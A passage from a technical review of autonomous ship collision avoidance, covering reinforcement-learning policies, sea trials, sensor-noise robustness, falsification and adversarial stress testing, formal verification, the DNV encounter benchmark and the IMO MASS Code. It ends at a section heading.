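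### Ninety per cent on familiar maps

The simulated tests use two maps, each 2 km square. Mini Coastline has a shoreline and rectangular fish-farming zones that the vessel must not enter. In Mini Port, the vessel must pass through an opening in a breakwater and reach an anchorage. Each map has three fixed obstacles and three moving ones, which follow loops at constant speed and do not react to the vessel. Their routes, sizes and speeds change between episodes.

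| Method | Success, Mini Coastline | Success, Mini Port |
|---|---|---|
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| Learned policy with COLREGs in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| Learned policy with velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity-obstacle controller, not learned | 70% | 67% |

Each result for a learned method comes from three training runs with ten test voyages each, so a 93% success rate means 28 successes in 30 voyages. Cui and colleagues state that they ran the non-learning controller ten times, but ten runs cannot produce a success rate of 67%.

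Sim2Sea removes dangerous headings, while the third method in the table uses the same geometry to penalize them in the reward. In Mini Port, the penalty method did worse than the simple controller, which suggests that removing headings works better. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask, because Cui and colleagues do not specify whether the competing policies used the same network. Separate experiments without the mask, the picture or the memory had lower rewards and slower learning, but those results appear only as training curves.

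These success rates come from maps on which the policies trained, as did Lin and colleagues' results for Rotterdam. Six obstacles in four square kilometres is sparse for a test of congested waters. Success means arriving without a collision, whether or not the vessel followed the COLREGs. The moving obstacles follow no rules, so they do not cooperate when the second method makes a correct manoeuvre.

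### The sea trial

The real vessel has twin jet engines and a top speed of 32 knots, but it ran at a fixed 10 knots during the trial. Satellite positioning, AIS and radar supplied its observations. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin to watch for danger and could switch to manual control at any time.

Cui and colleagues laid the simulated maps over the real water, so the coastlines and static obstacles were the same lines and circles as in training. This is a sensible precaution for a first trial, because hitting a virtual breakwater does no damage. Data on real ships came from AIS.

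The paper describes the vessel's navigation as smooth and free of collisions, and shows its tracks on both maps. But it does not report how many runs the vessel made, how many real ships it met, how close it came to them or how often the operator took over. The tracks show that the vessel could complete the routes, but it is unclear how reliably it could do so, or whether any real ship came close enough to require a manoeuvre. The abstract places the trial in "congested waters", while the account of the trial calls it "open-water".

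#### Two versions that failed

Cui and colleagues also sailed two reduced versions of the system. The version trained without domain randomization kept swinging from side to side along its route, which they attribute to overfitting to the simulator's idealized motion. A steering delay could produce this pattern. If the real vessel responds later than the simulated one did, the policy corrects a second time before the first correction has taken effect, and then has to turn back.

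The version without memory did worse, turning erratically and colliding, presumably with virtual obstacles. The mask did not prevent this. It can remove a dangerous heading, but it cannot stop a vessel still swinging from an earlier turn.

Both failures fit the reasons for including randomization and memory. But the comparisons rest on a few plotted tracks, and the wind and current may have changed between runs. The version without memory also used a simpler type of network, so memory may not have been the only difference.

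#### What the trial covers

The trial is good evidence that a policy trained entirely in simulation can control a real vessel. The policy kept the vessel on a reasonable route despite real currents, steering delays and sensor errors. Most of the simulated results described so far do not show whether this is possible.

The trial is much weaker evidence about ports. A virtual breakwater does not bend the current, shelter the vessel from the wind or clutter the radar. It also hides positioning errors. If the satellite receiver is 5 m off, the virtual breakwater, unlike a real one, shifts by the same 5 m, so the vessel still clears it.

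A large ship in a channel would be a harder case for this design, because the policy controls only the heading and cannot slow down or stop when there is no room to turn. The policy is also untested in dense traffic that reacts to the vessel, because the moving obstacles in training never reacted and the number of real encounters is unknown.

Cui and colleagues believe theirs is the first successful trial of its kind on a vessel of this size. Baird Maritime's *Kobe University training ship tests collision avoidance technology* describes a similar project, which tested avoidance software on the training ship Fukae Maru. The software was developed with deep reinforcement learning and takes radar and AIS data as inputs. Cui and colleagues' claim may still hold, because the Japanese software selects a course, which a crew could follow by hand, while Sim2Sea steered its vessel directly.

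### Training with noisy sensors

Two simulation studies with static obstacles examine sensor noise and randomization more closely. In *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024) trained a policy to steer a 175 m container ship around a single obstacle. The ship detected the obstacle with a laser rangefinder whose noise level changed from one training episode to the next. This early test is very simple, without other traffic, wind, current or waves, but it addresses the useful question of whether it helps to tell a policy how noisy its sensor is.

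The researchers trained one policy that received the noise variance as an input and another that did not. The variance went up to 25 m² in training, which is a typical error of 5 m. They then raised the variance until the ship either strayed more than 12.7 m from its path before detecting the obstacle or came within 12.7 m of the obstacle.

The informed policy met both requirements up to a variance of 58 m², which is 132% above the training maximum, and the uninformed policy met them up to 44 m², which is 76% above it. The percentages are smaller for the typical error, which is the square root of the variance. At those limits, the typical errors were 7.6 m and 6.6 m, or 52% and 33% above the training maximum.

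The policies failed in different ways as noise increased. The informed policy failed because it left its path too early, and its closest distance to the obstacle rose from 40 m without noise to 64 m at a variance of 60 m². The uninformed policy's closest distance fell from 32 m to 11 m at a variance of 50 m². The informed policy's wider berth is clearly better in open water, but in a narrow channel, leaving the path early could run the ship aground.

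The policy's caution also depends on an accurate noise estimate. When Lee and colleagues gave the informed policy a false variance, the size of its manoeuvres followed the stated value rather than the real noise. If fog degraded the sensor but the estimate did not change, the policy would probably not add the extra margin the vessel needed.

The distances make both policies look safer than they are. The sensor sits amidships, so an obstacle alongside touches the hull at 12.7 m, half the ship's beam. The test does not account for the bow and stern, each nearly 90 m from the sensor.

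In *Robust Collision Avoidance for ASVs Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sim2Real Methods*, Han, Park and Woo (2025) randomized more conditions, including the starting point, the goal, and errors in sensing, position and steering. They simulated a small catamaran that also uses a laser rangefinder, and they used TD3, the algorithm that had learned to stay still in one of the Trondheim experiments.

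The policy failed to learn the task in 70,000 training episodes with randomization alone. Han and colleagues then added a curriculum that began in open water and introduced channel walls and obstacles in stages. They tested the resulting policies for 1,000 episodes in each of two new channels, with more obstacles than in training.

| Method | Success, 50 m channel | Success, 40 m channel |
|---|---|---|
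| Curriculum and randomization | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Plain TD3 | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Curriculum only | 85.8% | 82.6% |
| Velocity-obstacle controller, not learned | 79.4% | 74.0% |

In the narrower channel, combining the curriculum with randomization halved the failure rate of plain TD3, from 13.6% to 6.8%. The curriculum alone made the results worse, so it seems to help by making randomization learnable. In the plotted comparison, the policy trained with both also stayed farther from obstacles than the curriculum-only policy.

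This is in some ways a better test of robustness than Sim2Sea's simulated one, because it used new maps and added wind and current that were absent from training. But the disturbances were mild, with a current of at most 0.2 m/s. The errors in training were also small, with position errors of at most 10 cm, whereas the Singapore filter lost nearly all its benefit when errors in other ships' positions were typically 10 m. Han and colleagues have not yet tried the policy on their real boat.

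They do cite field tests by Batista and colleagues, in which a policy trained with domain randomization steered a real vessel along waypoints in a harbour despite wind and current. The harbour was confined water, but the vessel only had to reach waypoints, which is easier than avoiding ships.

### Can a cruder simulator work better?

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that a less realistic simulator can be better for training a policy meant for the real world, although the last two sections might suggest that a real vessel's policy should train in the most realistic one available. They trained four-legged robots to walk to a goal through unfamiliar buildings, using a depth camera to avoid furniture and walls.

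The researchers' simple simulator did not model the robot's legs. When the policy commanded a speed and direction, the simulator placed the robot where it should be one second later. The detailed simulator calculated joint forces and contact with the floor 240 times a second. The researchers then tested the policies on a real Spot robot from Boston Dynamics, whose built-in controller handled the walking.

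The policy trained in the simple simulator reached its goal in all 15 real episodes. The policies trained in two detailed simulators succeeded in 40% and about 67% of theirs. They often got stuck near obstacles, and one came too close to obstacles an average of 41 times per episode, compared with 3 for the policy from the simple simulator.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulator was much faster, so its policy got about ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The policies trained in detailed simulators also overfitted to errors in the simulated physics. For one robot, such a policy succeeded 49.8% of the time in the simulator it was trained in but only 22.3% in another detailed simulator, although both used the same physics engine.

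The simple simulator still benefited from some real data. The researchers measured how far Spot's actual speed differed from the commanded speed, and adding a small amount of similar error to training led the robot to take more efficient routes and helped more than detailed physics did.

#### From robots to ships

Sim2Sea similarly has its policy choose a heading and leaves the steering to a conventional controller, so the policy does not need an exact model of how the jets turn the vessel. Ships have long used autopilots to steer to a set heading. The approach could therefore suit small vessels that respond quickly to commands.

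The argument about practice time is weaker for ships than for legged robots. Simulating legs is slow partly because the simulator must calculate their contact with the ground, and a ship's motion involves no such contact. At the speed of the Sim2Sea benchmark, a simulator could calculate a ship's motion for 500 million steps, as many as the simply trained robot policy had, in about five seconds. The policy's computation would take far longer, so leaving out the hull forces would save little time.

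Detailed ship models often rely on coefficients borrowed from other vessels, so a policy could overfit to them and learn to exploit a turning response that the real ship does not have. A simpler model could reduce this risk, but so could varying the coefficients in training. Cui and colleagues do not report a comparison between policies trained on their simulator's three motion models.

In simulation, the Singapore policy coped with delayed steering but not with an unfamiliar current, and Eloot and colleagues' policy did far worse once the simulator became more detailed. Apparently, a model can safely leave out some details of the ship, but it can leave out forces that push the ship off course only if the policy or its controller can correct for them.

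The greatest difference between the robot and a large ship is inertia. Truong and colleagues warn that their method needs a good low-level controller. Spot's controller can carry out most commands almost at once, but no controller can do that for a large ship. With the Nomoto constants from the previous section and 10° of rudder, a ship takes about 100 seconds to turn through 40°, and at 4 m/s it travels 400 m in that time. A policy trained in a simulator where the ship turned instantly would learn to begin its manoeuvres hundreds of metres too late. Even a crude simulator for large ships must therefore model how long they take to turn and stop.

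## Searching for the scenarios in which collision avoidance fails

Testers obtained the success rates reported so far by drawing episodes from recorded or generated traffic, running the policy through them and counting the outcomes. This works for common situations but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a policy collides in one passage in 10,000, in a port with 100 ship movements a day. The port would have a collision about every 100 days, yet 1,000 random test episodes would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no collision. A tester would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one.

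Falsification is an automated search for scenarios in which a system breaks a stated requirement. The search program proposes a scenario, simulates it, measures how close the system came to breaking the requirement, and uses the result to propose a worse one. Falsification can find a rare failure in far fewer simulations than random sampling, but it needs a requirement it can score. Avoiding a collision is easy to score, but the duty to give way is harder because it concerns what a ship does over several minutes.

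### A duty to give way, as a number

Signal temporal logic is a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use it for three duties to give way. For a crossing, the duty is

always( crossing persists ⇒ eventually[60, 135] turned ∧ eventually[60, 210] clear )

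The numbers in brackets are seconds after the crossing begins, ⇒ means "if so, then" and ∧ means "and". The three conditions are:

- **Crossing persists:** another ship approaches from starboard on a collision course, and the situation lasts at least 60 seconds.
- **Turned:** the own ship's heading is at least 20° to starboard of where it was when the software detected the encounter.
- **Clear:** the ships are no longer on course to come within 1,800 m of each other in roughly the next seven minutes.

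The COLREGs contain none of these numbers. Müller and colleagues took them from earlier work on the open sea, and the numbers would not suit a channel. Two ships that meet in a fairway 300 m wide cannot be "clear" by this definition until they have passed each other.

The notation also gives a margin, which is positive if the ship met the duty and negative if it did not. For a single condition, the margin is the distance from the threshold. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "always" takes the smallest over the whole voyage. Müller and colleagues convert every margin to seconds, so that a large number in one unit does not hide a small one in another. They divide angles by the ship's maximum turn rate, 0.86° per second, and speeds by its maximum acceleration, 0.12 m/s².

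Suppose the own ship heads north at 8 m/s. A target ship comes from starboard, heading west at 8 m/s, and would pass 1,500 m ahead. The own ship starts turning after 45 seconds and settles on a new heading:

| Seconds since the crossing began | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 | 120 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 1° | 6° | 13° | 20° | 25° | 26° |
| Margin for "turned" (seconds) | −22 | −16 | −8 | 0 | +6 | +7 |

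The ship turned 6° more than it had to, so the best value in the window is 6 / 0.86 ≈ 7 seconds. After the turn, the ships will pass about 2,250 m apart. By 210 seconds, their relative velocity would have to change by about 3.5 m/s to put them back on a collision course, so the margin for "clear" is 3.5 / 0.12 ≈ 29 seconds. The margin for the whole duty is the smaller of the two, 7 seconds.

### How an optimizer lowers the margin

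The search program controls only the target ship. If the target arrives slightly later, it passes closer ahead, and the same turn by the own ship leaves less room:

| Distance at which the target would pass without a turn | Margin for "turned" | Margin for "clear" | Margin for the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | +7.0 s | +28.9 s | +7.0 s |
| 1,100 m | +7.0 s | +5.5 s | +5.5 s |
| 900 m | +7.0 s | −4.2 s | −4.2 s |

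In the last row, the own ship has turned far enough to satisfy one half of the duty, but the scenario is still a counterexample because the ships will pass only about 1,700 m apart. A real policy would not make the same turn each time, so the program has to simulate every candidate to find its margin.

Each candidate in the study is a list of 160 numbers that give the target an acceleration and a turning command every 15 seconds for 20 minutes. One of the three optimizers, CMA-ES, draws a batch of lists from a bell-shaped distribution and simulates each against the current policy. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the lists with the lowest scores and draws again. The other two, particle swarm optimization and simulated annealing, choose the next candidates differently. The search stops when the margin turns negative or after 320 simulations.

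The formula is also satisfied if no crossing ever occurs, and a simple search could get stuck among such voyages. Müller and colleagues therefore score the "if" and "then" parts separately. While there is no encounter, the score is a large constant plus the distance from having one, so the optimizer first creates an encounter and then searches for a violation.

They also restrict what the target may do. Once a crossing or overtaking encounter begins, the target must hold its course and speed as the stand-on ship, and in a head-on encounter it must turn to starboard. This prevents the search from counting a collision as a failure of the policy when the target caused it by breaking the rules.

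### Training on counterexamples

Müller and colleagues use counterexamples to train the policy, rather than handing them to developers once the system is finished. In each round, the optimizer searches from 16 new starting positions for scenarios in which the current policy fails. The resulting scenarios replace the oldest in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on random draws from that pool. As the policy improves, scenarios that expose its new weaknesses replace those that exposed its old ones.

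The baseline policy used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the same starting positions, but its target ships moved at random. Müller and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings for this baseline and reused them for the other policies, which favours the baseline. They trained each policy with ten random seeds and tested it on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 scenarios from the pools.

| Test | Trained on random traffic | Trained on counterexamples |
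|---|---|---|
| Random traffic: a duty to give way arose | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random traffic: complied when it arose | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random traffic: complied, or no duty arose | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random traffic: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Pool scenarios: a duty to give way arose | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Pool scenarios: complied when it arose | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

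Most of the voyages behind the baseline's 95.7% in the third row involved no duty that it could break. When a duty arose, the baseline broke it more than a fifth of the time, and nearly two-thirds of the time in the pool scenarios.

Training on counterexamples roughly halved the violation rate per encounter in random traffic, but the share of voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, because the new policies got into more encounters. Random traffic is a fairer test than the pools, which show a larger improvement but came from the training of these same policies.

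The policies also reached far fewer goals. They made wider avoiding manoeuvres, and the 20-minute limit left little time for them. A 10 km voyage takes about 17 minutes at 10 m/s, the top of the preferred speed range, and 22 minutes at the bottom. A longer limit might let more voyages finish, but a policy that completes fewer than half its voyages is not ready for use even in open water.

All these scenarios contain two ships and no land. Müller and colleagues avoided adding more adversaries because a third ship can easily bring the rules into conflict, as in the channel example at the start. A search would quickly find such conflicts, but they would be faults in the requirement, not the policy.

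### An adversary that learned one system's habits

An optimizer starts afresh on each scenario. Adaptive stress testing instead usually trains a second policy, the adversary, to cause failures, and aims for the most likely ones. If P(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance x at step t, the adversary tries to maximize

P(x₀) × P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …

over runs that end in a failure. In the standard reward, each step adds log P(xₜ), a failure earns a bonus, and a run that ends safely costs the distance by which the adversary missed.

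*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a ship whose avoidance software is a black box to the adversary. The software is a simple set of rules, not a learned policy. It ranks approaching ships by CPA, TCPA and closing speed, then responds to the most dangerous one by halving the throttle and turning to starboard by a fixed angle. It can respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about from the start.

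The adversary steers two target ships. After 250 seconds it can add up to five waypoints to each ship's route, turning the route by at most 30° at a time and always toward the destination. These limits are meant to keep the tracks plausible. An earlier version that controlled a single ship found near-collisions but no collisions.

The researchers trained the adversary on 100 traffic cases and scored it on the same 100. The best version, which has a memory of earlier observations, caused a collision in 68 of them. Over five training runs it averaged 66.8%, compared with 65.2% for the same algorithm without memory, so memory made little difference. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

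#### A mirror-image system

Sitorus and colleagues then made one change to the system under test, so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained adversary now caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 cases. They trained the adversary for another 10 million steps, choosing randomly between the two systems in each episode, and it then caused collisions in 55% of cases against either system.

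Reusing the first adversary as a fixed test would have made the new system look much safer, because that adversary missed at least 36 of the 55 cases in which the retrained one found collisions. The first adversary had learned to place target ships where a turn to starboard would lead, so a ship that turned to port avoided them.

The same problem affects any stored collection of difficult scenarios, including the fixed benchmarks developers use to compare systems. Old counterexamples are still useful for checking that a repaired fault has not returned, but a better score on them is weak evidence of improvement because they target the old system's weaknesses. This matters particularly for learned policies, since retraining can change their behaviour in all situations at once. A fair comparison requires searching each version afresh for failures, with the same effort.

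The retrained adversary was more general, but it found fewer collisions against the original system than the specialized one had, 55 compared with 68. A single adversary therefore misses some failures that remain in the system, and a tester would do better to keep several.

### Close encounters from recorded tracks

The adversary's target ships follow routes that no real ship has sailed. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (Sun, Zhao and Fu, 2026) instead starts from recorded traffic, using a year of AIS tracks from a part of the Singapore Strait about 6 km by 4 km. It selects two opposing flows, with 1,094 northbound tracks and 2,310 southbound. Close encounters are rare in such records, so the method builds them in two stages.

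The first stage generates new tracks with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each track into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the track from that list. Changing the numbers slightly produces a variation on a real voyage. A calibration step then adjusts the generated tracks so that their average position and overall spread are closer to those of the recorded tracks.

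The second stage takes 192 tracks from each flow and pairs them, shifting one track in time by up to five minutes either way in steps of 30 seconds. For crossings alone, this gives about 774,000 combinations. The program keeps a pair if the ships come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) of each other and if, at some moment when they are within half a nautical mile of each other, their predicted CPA is also below half a nautical mile and less than ten minutes away. It then marks the 100 seconds before and after the closest approach as the test window.

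#### How the method judges realism

Sun and colleagues compare the generated tracks with recorded tracks from ships that the network had not trained on. The measures include similarity in shape and overall distribution, and the area covered. The area covered was 98.0% of the real one for the northbound flow and 99.8% for the southbound flow, the best of the models they compared.

Some of this agreement comes from the method itself. Without the calibration step, coverage falls to 84.2% and 88.8%, so the high scores partly reflect an adjustment designed to match the spread of the data. The program also rejects pairs with the wrong angles, so the remaining crossings are near 90° and the head-on meetings near 180°. It smooths the tracks before pairing them, which helps explain why the motion looks smooth.

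The larger gap is that the network generates each track separately, so neither ship in a pair reacts to the other. In the real encounter that Sun and colleagues show for comparison, the southbound ship has already begun to avoid the other one. Two real crews would almost certainly have acted before their ships were 93 m apart, or agreed on something by radio. The researchers acknowledge that their checks support plausible geometry and motion but do not fully capture interaction. They leave closed-loop tests and expert review for later.

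Some of the encounters may also be collisions. Sun and colleagues describe their examples, with CPAs near 93 m, as close but non-colliding. But the median southbound ship is 183 m long, so in a crossing at that distance the other ship could hit its bow or stern.

These scenarios are still a better starting point for a port than straight courses in open water, because their routes and speeds come from local traffic. The study does not run a collision avoidance system through them, so it is not yet known whether they expose failures.

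### Unrealistic failures and empty searches

The collisions that Sitorus and colleagues found are easy to dispute. The target ships have no avoidance software and are rewarded for steering toward an interception. The reward also favors smooth changes of heading, but a smooth track is not necessarily a likely one, so the adversary is not really finding the most likely failures. It is also unclear how many of the 68 collisions any system could have prevented. Giving each scenario to a planner that knows the target ships' routes in advance would separate the avoidable collisions from the rest.

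Developers should not dismiss such failures altogether, because ships sometimes break the rules and Rule 17 requires the own ship to act when they do. A contrived scenario can also expose a fault that matters in ordinary traffic. For example, a system that considers one ship at a time will have trouble in any busy anchorage, even if the other ships follow the rules. Müller and colleagues make the target ships follow the rules, as the Intelligent Sailing Model does for ordinary test traffic. This makes a failure easier to attribute to the policy but leaves out encounters with negligent crews.

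A search that finds no collisions is harder to interpret. Sitorus and colleagues show two cases in which none of their three adversaries caused a collision. In one, the first target was too far away and the second too slow to intercept the own ship. In the other, the targets' possible routes did not meet the own ship's route in a way that allowed a collision. In another case, a search using only two of the adversaries would have made the encounter look safe, but the third adversary caused a collision by turning a target much more sharply.

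Random testing supports a statistical bound on the collision rate. If a policy has no collisions in n independent episodes, its collision rate in the kind of traffic tested is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A directed search gives no such bound because its scenarios are not a random sample, so the 68% measures the adversary and is not a collision rate.

Both kinds of test can find only failures that the simulator can represent. An adversary that controls only the routes of target ships cannot reveal failures in which the own ship squats and touches the bottom, a current sets it onto a pier, or a fishing boat without AIS crosses ahead. Adding sensor errors and currents to the search would help, but it would also enlarge the search space, so a search that found no failures would be less informative.

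### A proof for two ships on the open sea

Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a requirement in every scenario within stated assumptions. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) built a checker around a neural network that permits only actions shown to comply with their formal version of the rules. They did not try to prove anything about the network itself.

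The checker tracks which of six situations the ship is in: no encounter, standing on, one of three kinds of giving way, or an emergency. When there is no encounter, the policy may choose freely. When the ship must stand on, the policy can only hold course and speed. When the ship must give way, the checker searches for manoeuvres that begin with a turn of at least 20° and bring the ship clear within 200 seconds, and the policy chooses among those. The check assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed.

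An emergency begins when the other ship might not cooperate. The checker calculates everywhere that ship could be over the next 180 seconds, assuming it accelerates at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction and stays below 10 m/s. If the own ship's straight path enters that region, a fixed controller takes over from the policy.

In simulated encounters, the constrained policy always complied with the formal rules and never collided, while ordinary learned policies often broke the rules and collided. The absence of collisions is a test result, not part of the proof. Krasowski and Althoff state that they cannot verify that the emergency controller minimizes risk, because the COLREGs do not define what minimizing risk means.

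The proof rests on five assumptions, and a channel undermines all of them:

| Assumption | In a channel |
|---|---|
| Open sea, without traffic separation or fixed obstacles | Banks and shoals restrict every manoeuvre |
| One other ship, and both are power-driven | Several ships may be close at once, some of them sailing |
| The own ship moves as the equations predict | The equations leave out current, sideways drift and shallow water, and let the turn rate change instantly |
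| The other ship's position, heading and speed are known exactly | AIS and radar have errors, and some vessels are missing |
| No encounter rule applies at the start | A ship may leave a berth or round a bend into an existing encounter |

Some of these could be repaired. The checker could reject manoeuvres that cross a shoal, and it could enlarge the other ship's region to allow for sensor errors. But each repair rules out more manoeuvres, and the checker may then find no permitted one that gives way. The second assumption is harder to remove. Krasowski and Althoff restricted the proof to two ships because of the same conflicts between rules, and no checker can guarantee compliance with rules that contradict each other.

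The limits on the other ship would also need to change, since pilot boats and fast ferries can exceed 10 m/s. Raising them would enlarge the region, which is already too large for a channel. A ship moving at 5 m/s can end up more than 600 m from its expected position after 180 seconds. Two such ships due to pass safely, 150 m apart, would therefore trigger an emergency while still more than 2 km from each other. If the other ship is ahead on a nearly opposite course, the emergency controller turns its own ship 90°, which in a narrow channel would put it across the fairway or into the bank.

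## Benchmark scenarios and permission to operate

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, decides whether it may sail with its collision avoidance software in charge. Flag states often rely on classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Three of the largest are DNV, ABS and Lloyd's Register. The evidence available to them can include results from a benchmark, a fixed set of traffic scenarios that every system must navigate.

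### VOYAGER AI at MARIN

MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) reports that Robosys Automation ran its VOYAGER AI navigation software against 55 traffic scenarios from DNV in a simulator at the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN). These scenarios include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships. MARIN also tested the software in dense traffic derived from AIS data, among fishing vessels, near the shore, in random encounters and in cases written by experts.

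The account is in effect Robosys's own announcement, and it contains no scores. MARIN obtained scores for safe, predictable and COLREGs-compliant navigation, and Robosys found them valuable for developing the software further, but both good and poor scores could be useful for that. The announcement also includes no explanation of how the software chooses a manoeuvre. VOYAGER AI may contain no learned policy despite its name, so the campaign cannot count as evidence about learned collision avoidance.

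The headline uses the word "validates", but according to the article the testbed will be able to validate such systems only "once mature". MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), published in May, calls the testbed a proof of concept. MARIN developed it over a year and a half for defence agencies in Singapore and the Netherlands. It chose the scenarios using the judgement of experienced seafarers and AIS data from two areas with different geography and traffic. The metrics cover safety, compliance with the COLREGs and operational performance. MARIN had scored two systems by then, partly to find out whether the scores were specific and explainable enough, but it names neither system and gives no results.

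The near-shore and dense-traffic runs are the most relevant to confined waters, but little is public about them. Neither account specifies whether the simulation included water depth or current, whether the other ships reacted, or how many runs MARIN made.

### Fifty-five encounters in open water

The DNV scenarios are much better documented. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2023) describes a free set of 55 standard encounters from DNV. The number and description match those in the Robosys announcement, so MARIN very probably used this set.

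The set is built from five types of encounter, in which the own ship meets another ship head-on, gives way to a crossing ship, stands on for a crossing ship, overtakes, or is overtaken. Five scenarios contain one encounter each, and fifteen cover every possible pair, including two of the same type. The remaining 35 contain three target ships, which matches the number of ways to combine five types in threes if types can repeat.

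The tester defines an encounter by choosing the target's bearing from the own ship, the ratio of their speeds and the time until they meet. A program then works backward from the meeting point to find the target's starting position. In the head-on example in DNV's *Input files*, the own ship heads north at 10 knots. The target starts 2° off the bow at 1.2 times that speed, and they meet after 15 minutes. The own ship covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time and the target covers 3, so they start about 5.5 miles apart. The coordinates are in the Skagerrak, the open water between Norway and Denmark.

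Whether a manoeuvre counts as correct depends on how the software classifies the encounter. DNV's default tolerance for "nearly reciprocal" courses is 5°, though users can change it. On a river bend, the software may therefore classify a head-on meeting as a crossing. If the other ship appears to port, the own ship would then be classed as the stand-on vessel, even though both ships should be keeping to starboard.

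#### The older Imazu problems

Before DNV published its set, many researchers used 22 traffic situations from a 1987 doctoral thesis by Imazu.

| | Imazu problems | DNV standard encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with one target ship | 4 | 5 |
| Scenarios with two or three target ships | 18 | 50 |
| When several targets would meet the own ship | All at the same time and place | At different times |
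| Variants with other speeds and positions | None | A companion program generates them |
| Land or shallow water | None | None, but the companion program can add shallow areas |

Pedersen and colleagues object that the Imazu ships always start in the same positions at the same speeds, although a small change in either can completely alter how a system responds. They also consider it unlikely that several ships would reach one point at the same moment. DNV's set of 55 scenarios corrects the second problem. In its double head-on scenario, for instance, the two targets would meet the own ship after 11 and 14 minutes. But DNV's scenarios are also fixed, so the first objection still applies unless the tester generates variants.

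*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* reports that a learned policy steering a simulated 320 m tanker reached its destination without a collision in every Imazu scenario. Steering the tanker is a more demanding test of handling than steering the small replica hull used in the Trondheim studies. But the sea was calm, the target ships never changed course, and the tanker always had room to turn.

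#### What a pass shows about a channel

Pedersen and colleagues intend the 55 encounters for rapid "pre-screening". If the software fails any of them, its developers have to revise it and run the set again. This is sensible, because a system that turns the wrong way in a simple head-on encounter is not ready for a harbour. Repeating the set after each update also shows whether the update broke something that used to work.

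A pass is weaker evidence, as the fourteenth scenario shows. One ship crosses from starboard while a faster one overtakes from the port quarter, much like the conflict between ships A, B and C in the dredged channel. The own ship must give way to the first and stand on for the second. Its speed appears to be about 20 knots, judging by the published distances. If it turned 90° to starboard after five minutes, it would clear both ships by roughly a mile or more, but it would also travel most of a mile to the side before its closest approach to either. A system could therefore pass this scenario with a turn that would run ship A, at the eastern edge of its channel, aground almost at once.

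The scenarios also allow more time than confined waters often do. In the 20 that Pedersen and colleagues list in full, the ships meet after 10 to 20 minutes. Two ships approaching each other around a headland at 10 knots each would meet in three minutes if they first detected each other one mile apart.

The scenarios are also public, so a developer can tune a system to them or even train a policy on them. Pedersen and colleagues recommend using the results to guide a wider automated search for failures. Their companion program can vary the encounters for this search, add shallow areas, and reject any target ship whose path crosses land.

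Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, proposes a broader set of 80 simulator scenarios, with separate sections for the open sea, restricted visibility, coastal waters and complex navigation. The coastal scenarios would at least test whether a system detects that its usual turn is blocked. But each would represent only one piece of coast, and the Froan tests showed how much the shape and size of the islands can matter.

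Local practice is harder to put into a benchmark. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which navigators in some areas followed informal rules instead of the COLREGs. They argue that autonomous ships must still follow the COLREGs, which apply to all ships. That is legally right, but a high compliance score does not show how a ship will fare among crews who expect it to follow the informal rules.

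### The IMO code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May. The Code covers both remotely operated ships and ships steered by software. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, so its provisions use the word "should".

The Code applies to cargo ships, with a lower limit of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). Sim2Sea's 17-ton vessel would fall far below that limit, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships where practicable. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. This standard applies equally to learned policies and hand-written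 rules, because the Code is meant to be neutral between technologies.

#### The operational envelope

Every ship under the Code should have an operational envelope, a description of what it can do and under what conditions. The envelope should include the geographic area, traffic conditions, environmental limits, and the division of tasks between people and software. The limits can differ between parts of a voyage, so a ship could have approval to sail autonomously across an ocean but need a crew in control near port.

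Each autonomous system on the ship also has its own operational design domain, with limits such as a maximum wind speed and wave height. The system should be able to detect whether it is within that domain. This is easy for wind speed, which a ship can measure directly, but much harder for conditions that a learned policy depends on and nobody has listed.

Two earlier experiments show the difficulty. The Singapore imitation policy did much worse when the researchers added a current, so its operating limits would have to include a maximum current, and the ship would need a way to measure it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the policy adjusted its caution to the noise level it was given, even when that level was false. A ship that relied on the same estimate to check its operating limits could exceed them without warning.

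#### Fallback in a fairway

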